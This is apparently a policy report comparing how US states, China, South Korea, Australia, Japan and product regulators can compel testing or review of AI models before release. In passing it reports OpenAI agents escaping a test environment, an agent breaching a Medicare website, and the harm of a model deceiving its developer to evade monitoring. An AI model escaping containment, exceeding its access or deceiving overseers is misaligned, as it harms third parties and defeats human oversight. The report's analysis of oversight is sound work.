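The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A company might treat that as a minor expense, but New York's attorney general can also ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. A developer that refused to file could therefore eventually be ordered to stop operating its models in the state.

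A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and it can expand the rules further than any California agency can. It can write regulations requiring companies to report or publish more, for example by sending the office their frameworks. It could probably use this power to demand full test results before each release. It would find it harder to claim the power to test models itself, because the clause that authorizes these regulations covers reporting and publication.

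### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit. A large developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or require an audit before a release.

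The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the release reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section.

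Section 10 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor should notice if the company skipped a test it had promised. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or decide whether the model is safe. If a company promised to question its model about 200 dangerous laboratory procedures but wrote poor questions, the auditor could confirm that it asked all 200 without having to judge their quality.

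The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act doesn't mention access to the model or its weights. An auditor could argue that it can't check some of the company's promises without running the model, and the company could reply that its records are enough. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

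Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted version on request, so they may see that the auditor found a serious problem without seeing the technical details.

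Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi and colleagues write of an "emerging patchwork". The laws are closer to a single standard for release reports, since one document can satisfy all three states, but closer to a patchwork for the audit, which only Illinois requires. The Illinois Act delays only the framework and the audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary gives the impression that release reports there begin in 2028.

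Illinois has a filing requirement like New York's, and the text from the Illinois General Assembly sets the same fine of $1,000 a day. A company that skips the audit could pay up to $1 million for a first violation. A company can instead comply with the Act by meeting a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict.

### SB 53 in its first year

California officials are still working out how to apply SB 53. In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices the state has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to prioritize incident reports.

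The study describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is generous because officials can read reports and receive complaints but can't examine a model. It concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also says the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so they know the subject well but aren't entirely detached from it.

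The concern about incidents is well founded, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, or to harm from a catastrophic risk. The European Commission treats serious thefts of weights as reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count as an incident, but not during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this exclusion as covering the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. That reading is open to some doubt, because a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

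Outsiders will soon have more evidence about how the law works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but starting in 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries of them. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. The first recommendations on whether to change the law's thresholds are due by 1 January.

### New York's testing centre and Virginia's study

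New York is setting up its own testing body, but the RAISE Act doesn't give that body the power to make developers hand over their models. On 10 November 2026, Governor Hochul announced the opening of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. It will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). The center started with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others.

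More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private donors and institutions. They will study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, who co-chairs the centre, also wants to find ways to stop agents from escaping their test environments.

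Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act won't give it access to unreleased models. In practice, its researchers should be able to test any model the public can use, and a developer could give them access to an unreleased one. The Act makes this easier, because supplying a model mainly for evaluation doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report. But a developer can refuse, as it can with CAISI or AISI.

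Hochul plans to look for more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. One obvious way would be to give the centre a right of access, since the state will already have the staff and computers to use it. Without that right, the centre will probably do most of its testing after a release, when it can warn users and press a company to fix a problem but can't prevent the first harm.

Virginia has chosen to study independent verification organisations, the private bodies that the FRONTIER Act would license to check developers' safeguards, but the study doesn't require developers to do anything.

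### What a state can get from a lawsuit

States can also sue AI companies under their general laws. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Florida has also sued OpenAI and is asking a court to limit the company's future models.

Florida's request shows how a lawsuit could lead to compelled testing. If a state proves that a company broke the law, a judge can order the company to change its conduct and can punish it for contempt of court if it disobeys. The order could require outside tests before each release, or forbid a release until the company has fixed a specific weakness. The judge could also issue a temporary order before the trial if the state showed that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm.

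A court order would have to fit the violation. If a state proved that a company had failed to contain its agents, a judge could reasonably require better containment and a test of it. The same case would be a poor basis for ordering tests for biological weapons risks. A ban on future models would be even harder to obtain, because the judge would have to predict the danger of something the company hasn't built, and the company would raise the free-speech objections that apply to federal bans.

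A lawsuit may also give a state access to a model before any judgment. Under California's rules of civil procedure, each side can demand to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronically stored information. The attorney general could argue that this includes a model involved in the case. The company would object that the model is a trade secret, and a judge might allow only supervised tests by a neutral expert. Even such limited testing could give California more access than SB 53 does.

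SB 53 preserves the state's remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law allows courts to forbid any unlawful business practice. The attorney general could therefore argue that a court should delay a model's release if it would breach the company's own framework. This argument is plausible, but SB 53 itself mentions only a fine, and a company would argue that legislators meant the fine to be the only remedy.

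Lawsuits are a slow and uneven way to make companies test their models. An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Google or Anthropic, and appeals could last longer than a model stays on the market. A state also usually needs an injury or a broken law before it can sue. Settlements are the main exception, because a company can agree within weeks to tests that a judge might never order.

### The federal order against state AI laws

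President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

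An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. The first two arguments are difficult for now because Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models. That could change quickly if Congress passed a bill with a preemption clause, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

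The task force could argue that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, since a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. The Supreme Court weakened this kind of argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. A duty to publish a report should be easier to defend, because a company can publish it without changing the model.

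The First Amendment is probably a greater danger to these laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that test results are facts about a product, unlike opinions about what counts as hateful. A developer would be better placed than the Justice Department to make this argument, since the speech is the developer's.

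Trump's order hasn't stopped states from legislating. New York finished the RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois added its audit requirement in July 2026. New York's final law is weaker than the June 2025 bill, but the order was probably not the main reason. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul negotiated the changes with the bill's sponsors after it passed, and they had agreed on them by the time she signed it, soon after the order.

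### The worked case in the states

The company in the example plans to release its model in 30 days. If today is 5 December 2026, the release falls on 4 January 2027, three days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The example also assumes that the company had more than $500 million in revenue in both 2025 and 2026 and offers its models in all three states.

| When | What the company must do |
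|---|---|
| Already | Publish and follow a safety framework, under California's law |
| By day 27 (1 January) | File ownership statements in New York and Illinois, and have a framework that meets New York's law |
| By day 30 (4 January) | Publish a transparency report that satisfies all three states |
| Normally every three months | Send each state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
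| During 2028 | Retain an auditor for the first Illinois audit |

The company could release the model four days early, on 31 December, and avoid the release reports that New York and Illinois would require. It would gain little, because California would still require a report with nearly the same content.

If a company promises in its framework to have an outside party test whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test to keep its launch date, the attorneys general of California and New York could each seek up to $1 million. Illinois couldn't penalise the company, because the duty to follow a framework doesn't begin there until 2028.

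State officials might not learn about the skipped test in time to act. The company's report is due only on release day, so an earlier warning would probably have to come from an employee. If an employee reported it on day 20, California's attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order delaying the release. The judge would have ten days to decide whether SB 53 allows anything more than a fine.

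## Which other countries require review before release?

In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and officials can delay the launch until they are satisfied. They mainly check the model's answers for forbidden content, and focus much less on what the model could help someone do. South Korea requires developers of very large models to assess the risks and report the results, but they don't need approval. Australia has announced a law that would require independent evaluations but hasn't published a bill. Japan's AI law has no penalties.

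### Which services China covers

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and AGORA (2023) reproduces an English translation. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that developers reach through an API. They set no threshold for training compute, so they can cover a modest chatbot, but they don't cover a frontier model that only its developer's staff use.

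Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That means the service could influence what people think or bring them together to act. Regulators apply this broadly, including to ordinary chatbots and image generators.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has provincial offices. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services nationally by 31 October 2026. An app that only calls a model already on file needs just a lighter registration with the local office, and 955 apps had one. Cui (2025) reported that 64 services had been filed nationally by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024.

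### How filing became a condition of launch

The 2023 measures don't expressly require filing before launch. They refer to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a company to file within ten working days after its service starts. Regulators turned this filing into a review before launch through their own practice.

The fullest account of that practice comes from a pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company first completes the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For a public-facing product, it then goes through a second filing designed for large models and submits:

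- a report on its own security assessment;
- its agreement with users;
- its rules for labelling training data;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- its test questions.

The company also creates test accounts so that the provincial office can try the model. Some of the lawyers said the regulator had outsourced this testing to other organisations. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again. It can't formally fail this way, but the process may take a long time. The lawyers disagreed on whether every provincial office runs tests or some just forward the documents to Beijing. The procedure may well have changed since 2024.

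Scholars disagree on what to call China's process. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, describes it as a registration, while Matt Sheehan describes something closer to a licence, because officials withhold acceptance until they consider the model safe. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better, although the 2023 measures lack the deadline for officials and the way to appeal that a normal licensing law would include. Compliance Week contrasts China, which "publishes its gate", with Washington's use of informal pressure. China does publish the test standard, but companies can't look up how officials reach a decision.

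Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Nationally, 133 services completed the process in September and October, or about two a day. At that pace, officials probably can't study most of them in much depth.

Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC may take down services launched without filing, particularly those with many users, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Article 19 of the measures also requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help, which effectively gives regulators the power to investigate after launch.

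### What the company has to test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standard lists 31 risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, promoting violence or pornography, discrimination, infringing copyright, and damaging someone's reputation.

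| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

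The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company writes all the questions itself and must update them at least once a month.

The company must also check its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from that source is "illegal and unhealthy". Inspectors then examine at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the reasoning as "safe in, safe out", although a model can still produce a forbidden answer by combining harmless facts.

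These pass rates suit content moderation better than catastrophic risk. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 90% target applies to the whole sample, and a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on some risks. A model could therefore fail every question about one of those risks and still meet the target. An occasional insult or copied paragraph may be tolerable, but a single accurate recipe for nerve gas could be enough to enable an attack.

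After an important update, the company must repeat its internal assessment. The standard doesn't require officials to test the new version themselves.

### What the tests leave out

None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. Instructions for making a virus would presumably count as content that other laws prohibit, so a tester could mark them as a failure. But the test would show only whether the model refused on that occasion. The standard measures the model's direct output, before any outside filter changes it, but the tests don't call for a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

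CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) attributes this focus to the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions whether companies follow the standards closely while rushing to release new models.

China could add tests for dangerous abilities fairly easily. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that regulators who already enforce demanding content rules have the legal authority and the capacity to do so. The claim about authority is persuasive because officials already see models before launch and the 2023 measures refer to national security. Capacity is more doubtful, since someone who can recognise a forbidden political opinion may not be able to judge a laboratory protocol. State bodies have started work on a wider safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators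 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns behind it.

### Internal use and open weights

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model internally for as long as it likes without filing it.

The measures may not cover publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services, and a file that people download and run themselves isn't obviously a service. The developer can probably publish the weights without going through the large-model filing, but anyone who uses them to run a public chatbot in China has to file. Most leading Chinese developers also offer their own chatbots, so officials usually see the model at some point, though not necessarily before the weights are online.

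In July 2026, policy analysts interviewed in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that the Chinese government might soon change its approach to open-weight models. It did so through export law in October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to China's export control list. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Although the list is still a draft, exporters have had to register any of the 40 before export since 16 October.

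Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the proposed ban covers AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, and that language models officials consider "world-leading" could face limits on deployment abroad. Registration applies when a company licenses technology to someone abroad, among other cases. An open licence that lets anyone in the world use a model might count as licensing it abroad, but the ministries haven't settled that.

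Companies already seem to be reacting to the proposal. Alibaba withheld the weights of the full version of its latest Qwen model, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. They may also be responding to hackers' use of Chinese models in real attacks. If the licensing rules take effect, officials could ask for test results before approving an export. This would give China a way to review models for dangerous abilities, which its filing system does not provide.

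### Other Chinese changes in 2025 and 2026

China has mostly extended the content rules to new products. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, companies have had to label AI-generated material since September 2025, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law the following month added an article on AI ethics and risk assessment. Rules on AI services that imitate a human personality took effect on 15 July 2026. They require providers to watch for emotional dependence, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A companion service needs a security assessment once it reaches thresholds such as a million registered users.

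Enforcement has grown too. The first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In July, the state planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law.

The most relevant change for frontier models concerns agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes tests of whether an agent can escape a closed environment, it would fill one of the larger gaps in the current system.

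### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the government set by decree and which is ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

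The Act requires testing and reporting, but it doesn't list particular tests or make release depend on the ministry's response. Meeting the threshold alone may not bring a model under Article 32, because the ministry also considers whether the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no system that met all the conditions.

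If the ministry suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand documents, inspect the company's premises, and order the company to stop or correct the violation. Officials might use such an order to hold back a model whose developer had skipped the risk assessment. They would find it harder to use one against a developer that had done the assessment properly and found a danger it considered acceptable. The article doesn't mention testing the model itself, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a research body, relies on cooperation.

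The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 30 seconds. If a developer skips its tests, the ministry must first issue an order, and can fine the developer only if it disobeys. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

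### Australia's proposed standards

Australia doesn't yet require anyone to test a frontier model. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described them as a move from voluntary to mandatory rules, with legislation expected early in 2027.

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, explained the approach in a speech on 8 October. He argued that companies under competitive pressure neglect voluntary codes, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models (*Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности*, 2026). The state would therefore set a standard for a company's safety process, and the company would find, test and document its own risks. Australia regulates workplace safety in a similar way.

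The government went further on 10 November, after a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics website in June. The government had learned of the incident only in September. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers promised "strong mandatory safety and security protections" that would apply to all frontier AI companies wanting to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, including managing serious risks, publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents rapidly and allowing independent evaluation of models.

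Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute is part of the industry department, so requiring developers to grant it access would give the government the power to test, which is stronger than requiring them to hire a private auditor. The institute's current job is to monitor and test AI and advise other regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

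The announcement doesn't specify whether evaluation must happen before release, which version of the model the institute would get, or whether the regulator could delay a release after a bad result. It also sets no threshold or start date.

A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, which don't change the law. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". For companies that train their models overseas, evaluations through the international network of AI safety institutes could count instead. Companies would then not have to repeat the same tests in every country, but Australia would depend on foreign institutes, some of which have no legal right of access themselves.

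### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, does not require companies to test AI models before release. It is mainly meant to encourage the development and use of AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The Act has no fines and no compute threshold.

Japanese officials who learn of a dangerous model can ask its developer for information and publicise the answer. This may work with a domestic company that values good relations with the government, but it gives officials much less influence over a foreign developer in a hurry to release. Japan's AI safety institute writes evaluation guides but can't compel anyone to hand over a model.

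| Authority | China | South Korea | Australia, as announced | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Yes, mainly for content | Yes, for the largest systems | Yes, with the tests left to companies | None |
| Duty to report | Yes, before public launch | Yes, with no requirement to wait | Incidents and safety frameworks | None |
| Duty to be audited | None for models in general | None | Independent evaluation | None |
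| Power to test | Yes, in practice | Documents and premises only | Probably, through the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Power to stop release | Yes, in practice | Only by ordering a company to end a violation | Not mentioned | None |

### International agreements

Governments have also used international declarations to ask companies to promise outside testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

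The Seoul commitments are vaguer on outside testing. Companies should consider evaluations by independent experts or governments "as appropriate", and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all. A company can meet the second commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved. The commitments still had some influence on later law, since California now requires large developers to publish a similar safety framework.

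The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

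10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

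The third aim comes closest to compelled testing, but there is no agreed text yet. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact could cover nearly all frontier developers because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but such a broad membership will also make strict terms harder to agree on.

None of these agreements gives an official the right to demand a model. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call are political promises that no court or regulator can enforce. If the Manchester Compact became a treaty, it would bind the governments that joined, but a country such as Britain would still need to pass a law before it could make a company comply.

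### The worked case in China and South Korea

The company in the example plans to release its model worldwide on day 30, 4 January 2027. Its obligations in China depend on whether "worldwide" includes the mainland. If it offers no service there, it has nothing to file, but the CAC can have the service blocked if people in China can reach it anyway.

The company might want to launch a public chatbot in China, if local rules on foreign investment allow it. This is plausible, since Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to Yicai's *9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If the company files today and the process takes two months, the average Beijing reports, it could launch in China around day 60. It could still release the model elsewhere on day 30.

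The review might still miss the model's most serious risk. If the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus but refuses direct requests, it could pass all three tests, and officials would have no reason to check what happens when someone gets around the refusal.

A Chinese developer with the same model could release it abroad while waiting for the filing. Bit Wise suggested some companies might do this. Since October, the developer may first have to register the release as an export.

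In South Korea, the model's compute is three times the threshold. If the model also meets the ministry's other conditions, the company must assess and reduce its risks and submit the results, but can release it on day 30 without waiting for a reply. The company may also need a representative in the country, depending on its revenue and number of Korean users. If the company does none of this, the ministry can order it to comply, but the promised year without fines will last until at least 22 January, 18 days after the release.

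## Which AI products already need approval before sale?

Companies already need outside approval before selling some AI products, such as diagnostic software, or running some AI services, such as driverless taxis. The approval covers one use of the AI, and the general model underneath may never have been reviewed separately. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require checks before sale for more uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, though for most of these uses the company will do the checking itself.

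### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and finished AI systems. A system can count as "high-risk" if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system also counts if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and existing law requires an outside check of that product.

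The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use home heating to explain what a safety component is. AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide, but AI that only schedules the heating doesn't, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

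A company can keep an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it does only a limited job, such as structuring CV data, and doesn't materially influence decisions. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a company that uses it must document its reasoning and register the system, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

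Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for things such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the July 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules start |
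|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts and most other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an assessment, as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the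 design.

A provider can complete a self-assessment without any official agreeing with the result. It verifies its own quality management system and compares its own technical documentation with the Act's requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, require further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also inspect the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means. If it refuses a certificate that the law requires, the provider can't sell the system. The body therefore has more influence over a release than the auditors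 in Illinois will have over frontier models.

The Digital Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of some tests before sale. These cover high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the tests to notified bodies. The rule excludes medical devices and other regulated products and in practice mostly applies to biometric systems, so it doesn't let the AI Office test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

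### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Some software that only supports a doctor's decision falls outside these rules, depending partly on whether the doctor can evaluate its advice independently. Software that the rules cover has three main routes to market.

| Route | When a company uses it | Evidence it needs |
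|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on sale | Tests showing that the new device is substantially equivalent, sometimes with clinical data |
| De Novo | The device is new but its risk is low or moderate | Evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks, often with clinical data |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest-risk class | Scientific evidence that it is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials |

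The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices since 1995, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which a company compares its device with an earlier one and often doesn't need to run a large trial. Innolitics, which advises device makers, counted 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, of which 84 were 510(k) clearances and two were De Novo.

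Language models have started to go through the same process. The FDA cleared UpDoc, software for managing insulin in adults, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). IntuitionLabs explains that the conversational part records patients' blood sugar, meals and symptoms, while a separate service carries out a physician's dosing instructions. This division probably made the review easier, because the FDA didn't have to decide whether to trust a chatbot to choose a dose.

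Medical AI products can sometimes be sold before they are approved. According to Innolitics, a pilot scheme called TEMPO lets the company Limbic sell a generative AI device that the FDA hasn't yet authorised, and Limbic will use data from real patients when it applies for authorisation.

#### Updates to a device

A device maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean repeated applications. Congress therefore created the predetermined change control plan in 2022. In its original application, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain an X-ray tool on images from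 a new scanner, but not sell it for detecting a different disease.

#### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body's certificate for most diagnostic software. From August 2028 the notified body will also check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements, except where the Commission decides that the medical rules already provide equivalent protection. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance.

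In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 give a similar role to "approved bodies". Companies can certify devices in the lowest-risk class themselves.

### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. To get a deployment permit, a company must specify the roads and conditions its cars can handle and supply evidence from its own testing. To charge passengers, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC approved a filing from the robotaxi company Waymo in August, and its decision reviews the rules (CPUC, 2026).

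The DMV can also restrict a permit after issuing it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

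*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) explains that the DMV imposed the ban by modifying the company's deployment permit. Rules adopted in April allow such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The cars can still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

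The bar has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly before the DMV lifts it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the company had already tried to fix the problem after similar incidents in May, so the DMV has good reason to ask for evidence. A regulator would find it much harder to bar a chatbot from one dangerous subject, because users can keep rephrasing a question until the model answers it.

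Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national approval system for self-driving vehicles. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles used to assess this must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and a company can commit a crime by hiding relevant safety information. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

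### One model in two products

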